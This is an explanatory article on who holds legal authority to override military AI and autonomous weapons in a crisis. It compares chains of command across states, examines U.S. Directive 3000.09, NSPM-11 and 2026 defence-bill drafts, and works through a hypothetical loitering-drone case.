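# Who may override a military AI in a crisis: government command authority over autonomous systems

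## Command authority and what it means to override a military AI

Command authority is the legal right to give orders to a military force and decide how it fights. Every state assigns that right to particular offices, and lawful orders pass from the head of state or government to the units through a line of office-holders called the chain of command. For most of history, the last link in that chain was a person who could question or refuse an order. Armed forces have since put machines in that position. Some are weapons that select and attack targets on their own once a crew switches them on. Others are programs that list targets for an officer to approve.

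Overriding a military AI means stopping or changing what it is doing or is about to do. States have had rules about who commands soldiers for centuries, and they apply those rules to machines largely unchanged. The rules work well enough in routine operations but are harder to apply in a crisis. The head of government may be on an aircraft with a bad radio, an enemy may jam the link to a drone, or a missile crew may have ten seconds to notice that its own battery is about to fire at a friendly jet.

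### Delegation and the four forms of override

No president or prime minister can approve every shot, so superiors delegate some decisions to subordinates, within stated limits, and may take them back. An air defence general might allow a battery commander to fire at any unidentified aircraft inside a 30-kilometre circle until dawn. Most such delegations are set out in the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and on whose approval troops may use force. Predelegation is delegation made before a crisis that takes effect only under stated conditions, for example if nobody can reach the leadership.

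Legally, a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon has in effect decided in advance on every attack that falls within its settings. The commander has not delegated those decisions to the machine, because a machine holds no office and cannot receive authority. Investigators will look for whoever chose the settings after a bad attack, but preventing one depends on whoever can still change them.

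An override can take four forms:

- **Refuse permission.** An officer looks at a target that the software has proposed, sees a school next to it and rejects it.
- **Abort.** An operator realises that a missile in flight is heading for an airliner and orders it to destroy itself.
- **Give a new task.** A commander takes a group of drones off the hunt for enemy radars and sends them to watch a bridge.
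- **Shut down.** A battalion commander has the crew switch off a battery that has just fired at a friendly aircraft.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, give a similar list of what human commanders must keep at every level: the power to initiate an action, monitor it, intervene, redirect it or end it. American policy writes some of this into the hardware. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), designers must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or go back to the operator for further input. (The department has used the name Department of War since September 2025, but the law still has the older one.)

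The four forms of override differ considerably in how much they disrupt an operation. Refusing a target gives up only that target. Shutting down a missile battery during a raid leaves everyone it protects without cover, so a commander who suspects a fault but isn't sure has reason to leave it running. Giving a new task is the least disruptive of the four but the most technically demanding, since it needs a working link and a machine that can accept new orders during a mission.

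### Right, means and time

An override works only if someone has the legal right to order it, someone has the physical means to carry it out (a console, a radio link, a code, a power switch), and enough time remains. The legal right and the physical means often belong to different people.

Suppose an armed drone boat starts tracking a fishing vessel at night. The admiral in charge of the mission has the authority to call it off but is asleep ashore. The sailor at the console has an abort button, but standing orders reserve the decision for the admiral. An engineer at the company that maintains the boat's software could disable the boat from her desk, but she is outside the chain of command.

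The right to override a military AI normally rests with the office-holders above it in the chain of command and anyone to whom they have delegated that right. The ability to override it depends on how the system is built, and people outside the chain may well have it, such as a contractor, an ally who runs the satellite, or an enemy who has broken into the network. Someone who stops an attack without the right to do so might be a saboteur, or might be the only person who prevented a disaster.

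Time is a matter of addition. The override succeeds only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to get approval + time to send the command < time until the weapon strikes.*

In a hypothetical case, a missile needs 60 seconds to reach its target. Its crew needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake, 10 to decide and 5 to send the abort command, which leaves 25 seconds to ask a superior. If a call to headquarters takes two minutes, the superior has formal authority to abort but cannot use it in time. The state can then delegate that authority to the crew, build a weapon that waits for an answer, or accept that some mistaken shots will not be stopped.

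A crisis can take away the right, the means or the time to override a military AI. The death of a leader makes it unclear who has the right, jamming removes the means, and a fast attack removes the time. The remedies also interfere with each other. Delegation saves time by giving the right to more people, some of whom will use it badly. A remote shut-off switch lets the leadership stop a weapon from far away, but an enemy who steals the codes can stop it too.

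### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by a person's role in finding a target, deciding to attack and firing. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) describes three categories. With a human in the loop, the system needs human input before it attacks. A GPS-guided bomb, for example, steers itself to a target that a person chose. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can halt it, as with the American Patriot air defence system in its automatic mode. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene in the individual attack. Miller, a US Army lawyer, writes that militaries have reason to want this last kind of weapon because it operates far faster than people and keeps working when jamming cuts the communications link.

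Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defines the positions in terms of override. On the loop means that a person has a standing power to override the system. Off the loop, his term for the third position, means that nobody can guide or override the system after deployment. The Pentagon does not use the loop vocabulary, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first two positions to official categories, and the match for the third is easy to infer.

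| Position of the human | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing | Nearest Pentagon category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Chooses or approves the target | No attack | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| Out of the loop | Sets limits beforehand | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous weapon without supervision |

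The third column matters most in a crisis. If the operator is dead, confused or cut off, a system with a human in the loop stops firing, while a system with a human on the loop keeps firing. One side of the argument over autonomy worries about a defence that does nothing while missiles land, and the other about a weapon that carries on after everyone would have wanted it to stop. The first worry is justified for systems with a human in the loop, and the second for systems with a human on the loop.

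The labels describe who picks the target, but they don't indicate whether anyone can call the weapon back. The Department of Defense counts many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target before launch. After launch, the crew may have no way to abort, even though a human was in the loop when the decision was made.

The engineering doesn't settle the human's role either. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run the whole mission by itself. But Just Security reports that, according to the company in 2023, the operator still makes the final choice to engage or abort, which puts a person in the loop. When a machine can work either way, the operator's role is set by an order, which somebody in the chain of command can change. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian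 intelligence described in 2025, reportedly finds and attacks targets with no operator involved, even where jamming blocks radio control. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule.

A decision-support system can recommend targets but cannot fire on them. A person can always refuse its proposals, so in principle its users have the strongest form of override. That override is weaker in practice. Wood observes that someone whose job is to press a button for weapons release may not understand the machine and the situation well enough for the press to be a real decision. An officer who receives one proposal an hour can check it, but one who receives a proposal every minute is mostly checking for obvious mistakes. The officer also needs a reason to refuse, which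 the information on the screen may not provide.

The legal treatment also differs. The American directive covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so a program that only proposes targets appears to fall outside it. Newer products are harder to place in the Pentagon's categories. Just Security cites what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is also hard to know which of these steps a commander would have to refuse in order to stop the last one.

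### Who commands: six chains compared

The right to override a military AI belongs first to the people at the top of the chain of command. States differ on who those people are and on what happens if they are no longer there.

| | Top of the chain | Route to the forces | Role of parliament | If the top is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | President | Secretary of Defense, then combatant commander | Congress declares war and votes money | Vice president, then Speaker of the House, president pro tempore of the Senate, Cabinet secretaries |
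| United Kingdom | Prime Minister decides; Defence Council holds command | Chief of the Defence Staff, then service and operational commanders | Commons debate by convention, with exceptions | No automatic successor; Cabinet governs until the monarch appoints a new Prime Minister |
| Germany | Defence minister in peace; chancellor in a state of defence | Inspector general, then operational command | Bundestag must consent to armed missions abroad | Deputy chancellor |
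| China | Chairman of the Central Military Commission | Joint Staff Department, then theatre commands | Formal election of the state commission's chairman | No published rule of succession to the command |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and General Staff, then regional commands | Upper house consents to use of forces abroad | Prime minister, as acting president |
| NATO | North Atlantic Council, by consensus | Supreme Allied Commander Europe, then joint commands | Each member follows its own law | Deputy Supreme Allied Commander; each member's own successor for its own forces |

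Under section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Combatant commands*), the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, a joint headquarters that directs operations in a region or field, unless the President directs otherwise. NSPM-11, a 2026 presidential memorandum on military AI, has its own definition of the chain. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside the chain. The Chairman may transmit orders and oversee the combatant commands, but neither task brings any command authority. The Army and the other military departments are also outside it. They organise, train and equip forces and then provide them to the combatant commands, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* sets out. The offices that buy a military AI probably know it best, but that role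 does not give them the authority to order it to stop during an operation.

Section 164 lets combatant commanders employ their forces as they think necessary, set the chain of command within their own headquarters and assign command functions to subordinates. This is the legal basis for a good deal of delegation of authority over autonomous weapons. The President or the Secretary can withdraw or narrow that delegation.

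If the President dies, command passes to the vice president along with the office. The Secretary of Defense is next in the chain of command but only sixth in line for the presidency. The Twenty-fifth Amendment also lets the President, or the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet, temporarily transfer presidential power to the vice president. A White House order of December 2020 put the Deputy Secretary first in line for the Secretary's post, followed by the secretaries of the military departments and then a long list of other civilian officials. Anyone who held a listed post only in an acting capacity was ineligible to succeed, so an administration with many acting officials may have far fewer eligible successors than the list suggests.

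Britain separates the decision to use force from command of the armed forces, as Sebastian Payne of Kent Law School explained to MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). The Prime Minister makes the decision under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name. The Defence Council, a body within the Ministry of Defence, commands the forces under a 1964 Act and shares that command with the monarch. Courts have declined to rule on whether a use of force is lawful, which leaves Parliament as the only outside check, and a weak one. Most deployments in recent decades have had the Commons' prior approval, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, but ministers sent military assets to Mali in 2013 and struck Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018 without it.

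The uniformed chain of command changed in April 2025. The Ministry of Defence announced in the UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) statement that the Chief of the Defence Staff would command the heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force, which no previous holder of the post had done. The arrangements for replacing a prime minister remain loose. According to the Institute for Government's *The deputy prime minister and first secretary of state*, the constitution has no provision for an acting prime minister. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care in 2020, Dominic Raab took on his daily duties as first secretary of state, though no formal rule made him the replacement. Louise Haigh, who has held that title since July 2026, has no automatic claim to the role either. This hardly matters if a decision can wait until the Cabinet meets, but in a more urgent case, settling who may speak for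 the government could use up the time available.

Payne placed Germany at the opposite extreme from the United States and France, with what he called a parliamentary army. Under the Basic Law, the German constitution, the defence minister commands in peacetime and command passes to the chancellor when a state of defence takes effect. The Bundestag must consent to armed missions abroad, except in emergencies, and can revoke its consent, in effect overriding a whole operation by vote. If an armed attack on German territory prevents the competent bodies from declaring a state of defence at once, the law treats the declaration as having taken effect when the attack began, so the chancellor might already be in command in the first minutes of a war without knowing it.

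In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party. The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, normally with the same members, and the chairman has overall responsibility. If the state presidency fell vacant, the vice president would succeed to it but would not gain command of the armed forces by doing so. No published rule makes any of the commission's vice-chairmen the chairman's successor, so the Party's Central Committee would have to choose a new chairman. Russia's constitution is clearer about succession. The President is supreme commander-in-chief, and if he cannot serve, the prime minister takes over his duties until an election, which must be held within three months. The constitution names nobody after the prime minister.

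NATO is an exception because it owns very few forces. Members lend units to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, by custom an American general, but legally keep full command of them. Many also attach caveats, which are national limits on where their troops may go or what they may do. At least two parties, the NATO commander and the home government, therefore have a right to stop an autonomous weapon on loan, but neither alone has a secure right to make it fire.

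### Central control and mission command

Even armies with a clear chain of command differ in how much they leave to senior leaders. Under central control, senior leaders make the important decisions and subordinates ask before acting. Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, which is called the commander's intent, and lets them decide how. For example, a captain ordered to hold a bridge until noon so that the division can cross may find the bridge destroyed. If he understands the purpose of the order, he moves his company to the nearest ford without calling anyone. Prussian officers developed mission command in the nineteenth century, when armies had grown too large for one general to see, and most NATO armies now teach some version of it.

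The main argument for mission command is that the person on the spot sees things that headquarters does not and can act before the opportunity passes. Units that already know the purpose of the operation can also keep operating if an enemy destroys their headquarters or jams its radios. Mission command requires trust and training, and commanders must accept that some subordinates will make mistakes.

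Central control makes most sense where one wrong act could change the whole conflict. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers closely supervised the naval blockade because a single captain's shot at a Soviet ship might have started a war. A captain who knows the waters around his ship still cannot know what the two governments are saying to each other in private. Central control also leaves decisions to a president, whom voters can remove, rather than to a lieutenant. Its drawbacks are delay and dependence on a few people and a few communication lines. Most forces combine central and local control. In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, while a soldier under fire may shoot back without asking. People disagree about the cases in between, where the choice depends on whether a wrong local act would do more harm than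 a late central one.

Machines upset this balance by making central control easier and mission command harder. One headquarters can send a new restriction to a thousand drones at once, but a mistake or an intruder can reach them all the same way. A drone that loses contact falls back on its last settings, whereas a captain would act on the purpose of the operation. Annett and Giordano argue that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately or weigh the moral consequences of what they do. Software has probably become better at interpreting intent since they wrote in September 2025, but mission command also requires subordinates to answer for their choices, and better software cannot make a machine accountable.

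Their own proposal gives software more freedom to sort intelligence but requires immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. Designers set the basic logic, operational commanders set the limits of the mission, and supervisors in the field stay in live contact and can halt the system. They admit that human judgement takes time but think the delay is worthwhile. The live contact is the weaker part of the proposal, because it is what is most likely to fail on a jammed battlefield, and they require the chain of accountability to work without failure at the moment of attack.

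### Command responsibility

Someone who can override a system and doesn't may have to answer for it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, international law can hold a commander criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit, even if the commander never ordered them. International courts look for four things:

1. The accused was a superior with effective control over the people who committed the crime.
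2. Those people committed a war crime, or were about to.
3. The superior knew, or should have known.
4. The superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent the crime, or to report and punish it.

Under the "should have known" standard, Miller explains, commanders have a duty to seek out information that is reasonably available, and may not excuse themselves by citing assurances that they ought to have recognised as unreliable. The doctrine of command responsibility applies at every level of command, including the civilian leadership, but the standard varies. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies "should have known" to military commanders. For other superiors, the prosecution must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. The United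 States, Russia and China are not parties to the treaty, but the core of the doctrine binds them as customary law.

Most of these tests fit a machine badly. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which a drone doesn't have, so when an autonomous weapon kills civilians there may be no subordinate's crime for which the commander could share the blame. The knowledge test is also hard to apply, because a commander may know from testing that a weapon misidentifies one target in a thousand but have no way of knowing which one. The duty to punish doesn't fit either, since a machine can't be punished. The duty to prevent covers only measures within the commander's power, and a commander with no communications link and four seconds to act can do very little. Taken alone, that limit would reward officers for fielding weapons without an abort button, because they could never be charged with failing to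 press it.

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If doing so violates the laws of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

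Miller argues that control should be assessed across the whole operation, since commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger and are legally judged on how they planned, trained and set limits. He would therefore require that an autonomous weapon let commanders understand what it can and cannot do and pass that on to their troops, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. This deals with the missing abort button because commanders would be legally judged on the decision to send a weapon that nobody can stop into a place where it might need stopping.

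Wood reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a smart thermostat that keeps him comfortable and that he can set only in the morning. He wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. Wood holds that the thermostat was under his control all along and that the failure was his, because he didn't think of the colleague when he set it. By the same reasoning, a weapon that nobody can override after launch can still be under human control if the person who launched it chose the limits well. The comparison is partly convincing, but a weapon, unlike a thermostat, faces an enemy who works hard to push it outside the conditions its user foresaw. Wood's argument also assumes that states and companies act in good faith.

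An essay from the Hoover Institution traces responsibility further back, to the weapon's designers and testers and the politicians who approved it, since humans have the most control in those early stages and the least at the time of use. Its model is the air crash inquiry, which establishes whether the user or the technology failed and then traces who was responsible for the training or the component. This is a good way to find causes but a weaker basis for criminal guilt, because when blame is spread over hundreds of people across ten years, each person's share may be too small to meet the threshold.

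All three approaches focus mainly on choices people make before the weapon is in use. They are hardest to apply to an officer who takes over during a crisis. A deputy whose commander has just died inherits a running system, with limits that someone else set for a situation that may have passed. It remains unsettled what the deputy should have known and how many minutes the law would allow for finding it out.

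## The American rules on autonomous weapons

A U.S. officer who takes over a running autonomous weapon must work within limits that others have set, many of them Pentagon officials. Their main rulebook is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to the whole department, from the services that buy weapons to the combatant commands that use them. Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current version. Because the directive is departmental policy rather than a statute, the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

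### Which weapons need senior approval

A programme office must first classify its weapon. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone switches it on. Operator-supervised weapons count too, so adding an abort button doesn't make a weapon non-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. A type of target doesn't count as a specific group. A missile that an officer sends against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if it is set to attack any T-72 in a valley.

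An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Any one of the three officials at each review can block the weapon.

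Before development, the officials mostly examine the design and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, operators must have shown that they can use the controls properly, testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

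The approval covers only the weapon the officials reviewed. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, it has to go through both reviews again. This requirement could matter a lot for AI software, which developers update often, but the directive doesn't define a substantial change.

None of these officials commands forces. The under secretaries are the Secretary's staff, and the Vice Chairman, like the Chairman, is outside the chain of command. They can keep a weapon out of the arsenal but can't order a crew to abort an attack with it.

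### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one at a time;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

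The two defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. A piloted aircraft presumably still counts as equipment, so the exemptions would cover weapons that could kill a pilot by mistake. These systems are probably exempt because a ship's crew facing thirty incoming missiles cannot approve each shot, and a navy that waited for an under secretary to sign off on every upgrade might lose the ship.

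Weapons exempt from the senior review are still subject to the rest of the directive. They need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and acquisition staff should record why each one qualifies for the exemption. Combatant commanders may not use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. For instance, a commander could not take a gun that defends a base against rockets and set it to search a road for trucks.

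The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. It removes the two rounds of approval but leaves the directive's general design rules and testing requirements in force. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 has since required the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and the expected duration (summarised in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). It doesn't give the committees power to refuse a waiver.

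### Human judgment without approval of each shot

The directive's central requirement is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define this phrase. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every attack, since the directive also sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets.

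The reviewers look for judgment in the planning and use of the weapon. Suppose an officer studies a stretch of sea, confirms that no civilian ships are due and activates a weapon there for 40 minutes. The officer may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment without approving any individual shot. Activating the same weapon outside a busy port would be much harder to defend. The standard therefore covers both how engineers design a weapon and how commanders use it, and the right amount of human involvement varies with the situation.

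There is a decent argument for leaving the standard loose, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a city would stop a warship from defending itself. But the officials who decide what is "appropriate" work for the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders have no fixed measure to show that those officials decided wrongly.

The standard also doesn't guarantee an override, because an officer can exercise all the required judgment before launch and have no means of stopping the weapon afterwards. The department's AI ethics principles, which the directive incorporates, make a stronger commitment. The "governable" principle requires the department to build AI that people can disengage or deactivate if it shows unintended behaviour after deployment. It is hard to see how a weapon that flies beyond radio range meets this principle unless it can shut itself down, which would require a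 faulty machine to detect its own fault.

### What happens when communications fail

The directive has no separate rule for a lost link, when an unmanned system can no longer receive orders. The general requirement to break off the engagement or go back to the operator still applies. Since the system can't receive the operator's instructions without a link, it must break off.

This duty applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits, and losing the link does not by itself put a weapon outside them. For example, a drone with a two-hour search window might lose contact after 20 minutes. If it is still in the right area and finding the right kind of target, the directive does not require it to stop during the remaining 100 minutes.

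Communications trouble counts as a possible cause of "failure", as do jamming, spoofing and coding errors. Designers must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. Under the glossary's definition, this means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not eliminating the risk by never attacking.

The 2012 version had a more specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, these weapons could not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 version dropped that rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, since such a weapon may only engage targets that an operator selected. Neither version required fully autonomous weapons to stop if they lost contact.

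Operator-supervised weapons must meet a tougher test because, by definition, their operators must be able to end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed. Under jamming, a gun with a power switch beside its crew can probably still meet this test, but a remote weapon that can be aborted only over the jammed radio probably can't, so it may not qualify for the defensive exemptions.

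### NSPM-11 and the order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

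A system can have one of these properties without the other. A drone that follows its instructions closely but has no radio receiver is steerable, but barely controllable once it is in the air. If a program keeps proposing the wrong targets but can be reliably switched off, it is controllable and poorly steerable. Only controllability amounts to an override, and its definition doesn't specify who must act or how soon. An operator who aborts an attack with two seconds to spare has taken corrective action, but so have engineers who fix the software a month after the attack.

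The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass to achieve a lawful objective. Since it consists of individuals, software has no place in it. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable at every level for the lawful use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that this puts accountability inside the military chain and not with outside regulators. (Separate clauses, on suppliers that restrict or could disable military AI, came after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic earlier in the year.)

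Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see the memorandum as a "dramatic break" and that it stressed the right things about testing and control. That seems fair on testing, but the memorandum covers human judgment less thoroughly. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in it, and the closest passage criticises rival countries for paying little regard to "appropriate human oversight".

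Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive is the latest public text. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it.

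The effect of the rewrite depends on whether its drafters add controllability to the existing standard of human judgment or replace that standard with it. Adding it would require commanders to exercise judgment before an attack and have some means of correction afterwards, which would be stricter than the present rules. Replacing judgment with controllability might allow a weapon to pass because somebody can monitor it and update it later, even if little thought went into the launch. In July, while the rewrite was under way, Just Security favoured updating the definitions over starting again.

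### Did the January 2026 memorandum remove human judgment?

Human Rights Watch says a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum on AI apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

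The Human Rights Watch statement is wrong about the rules in force. An instruction about what suppliers must permit does not amend a directive about how the department designs and uses weapons. Hegseth could have cancelled the directive in January, but five months later the President ordered an update to it, which would make little sense if it had lapsed. Liang, writing after that order, still describes the human-judgment standard as established in Directive 3000.09.

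The worry behind the statement is better founded, because "any lawful use" is limited only by law, and the human-judgment standard is not a law. If the department deleted the standard, a supplier with such a contract would have no grounds to object to an autonomous weapon that the standard had ruled out. The memorandum therefore left the requirement in place but made it easier to remove without resistance from suppliers.

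### The 2027 defence bill

Congress can make the requirement harder to remove by writing it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in June 2026 in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law that Congress passes every year. According to Liang, the draft would turn the directive's review process into a statutory one and spell out what a weapon must have:

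- supervision by human operators;
- a method of intervening in an attack or terminating it;
- a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of target selection data and the logic behind it.

The committee's draft would set up a repository for incidents, including near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban the use of autonomous technology to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee kept that phrase from the directive and added some content to it. The draft also includes a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon and a plan for a robotics command.

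The draft borrows a good deal from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had introduced a few days earlier. That bill leaves room for exceptions. It would require supervision, a means of termination and a manual fail-safe only "when appropriate given system design", and all of its design requirements would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The maker of a small missile with no data link could argue that an abort function is neither appropriate nor practicable. If the committee's text included the same qualifiers, makers of the weapons that are hardest to stop would have the strongest case for an exception.

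Kelly's fail-safe is meant for systems that the enemy is jamming, spoofing or otherwise attacking, which is when an override is most likely to fail. It could work well on a crewed ship, because a sailor can walk to the gun. It is less convincing for a drone 80 kilometres away, because manual control also needs a communications link. The designer could add a second channel that is harder to jam. Otherwise the drone needs a preset action for when it loses contact, such as flying home, which isn't manual control in the ordinary sense.

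The incident repository may turn out to be the more useful idea. Kelly's version would require personnel to report cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired, so each refusal of a bad target would become evidence about the system. Without such a record, missions in which operators successfully overrode the system can look uneventful, and the next commander has no warning. Kelly models the repository on aviation safety reporting, and a separate provision lets operators raise concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal.

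Testing is a weak point. The committee relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Kelly would go further and bar the department from fielding any weapon that can attack without human supervision until a test team has tried to jam and deceive it and the Director has certified it. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the Director's office by two-thirds.

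The House Armed Services Committee's text tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and to take many of the same issues into account, but with less detail and more deference to the department. Congress would have to pass another law to weaken the rules in the Senate draft, whereas a future Secretary could weaken the House version by revising the directive again. The best argument for the House approach is that a directive can be corrected more quickly when the technology changes, although this also makes it easier to loosen in a crisis.

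The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026. In the Senate, a 50–46 vote to begin debate on 14 July fell short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released their joint text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to vote on it.

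It isn't yet clear whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons survived. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several related items under procurement and research, including standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, but no heading in either part mentions human judgment or the termination of attacks. This proves little, because such rules could easily be in a later part, as the waiver-reporting rule was in the previous year's act.

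### One weapon through the rules

Suppose the US Army wants a drone called Harrow. It carries a warhead, flies to an area 30 kilometres square and searches for up to 90 minutes for one type of mobile missile launcher. When Harrow finds a launcher, it dives on it. An operator watches the video and can abort the attack. If the link drops, Harrow keeps searching until its 90 minutes are up, then destroys itself over open ground.

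Harrow is autonomous because its operator picks a type of target rather than a particular launcher. The defensive exemptions don't apply because it is an attack weapon, so it needs both rounds of senior approval.

| Stage | Who can stop Harrow | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before formal development | Secretary of the Army; Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman | Drop the proposal, or refuse approval |
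| Testing | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, if the programme is under that office's oversight | Refuse to approve the test plan |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman | Refuse approval |
| Deployment | President; Secretary of Defense; combatant commander | Forbid its use or restrict it |
| Mission planning | Any commander between the combatant commander and the launch crew | Shrink the area, shorten the search or cancel the launch |
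| In flight, link working | The operator, or a superior who reaches the operator in time | Abort |
| In flight, link lost | Nobody | Harrow stops when its time runs out |

The Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary could also overrule the officials in the first three rows. If the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review for urgent military need, the under secretaries and the Vice Chairman lose their chance to reject the system. Congress learns of the waiver later, and the soldiers who have to launch the weapon may be the first people with a practical opportunity to stop a bad design.

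Suppose a battery launches six Harrows at 14:00 and the enemy jams their links at 14:20. At 14:30 the two governments agree on a ceasefire, to begin at 14:45. The President, who undoubtedly has the authority to call off the drones, orders all attacks to stop. The order reaches the battery at 14:35, but the battery can't reach the drones, and they keep hunting for targets until 15:30, 45 minutes into the ceasefire.

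It is unclear whether Harrow has broken the directive, which requires it to act consistently with the intentions of its commander and operator. At 14:00 they intended a 90-minute search, but by 14:35 they intended no attack at all. The directive doesn't specify which intention counts, and a weapon that can't receive messages can only follow the earlier one.

The reviewers could have dealt with this years earlier by asking for a different setting. If each Harrow destroyed itself after ten minutes without contact, all six drones would be gone by 14:30, before the ceasefire began. But an enemy who learned of the setting could defeat every Harrow with ten minutes of jamming. The under secretaries and the Vice Chairman would in effect have to choose between a weapon that the President can't recall and one that the enemy can disable. The Senate draft would also require them to consider the means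 of termination and the manual fail-safe, but a radio signal still wouldn't get through the jamming.

### The UN talks

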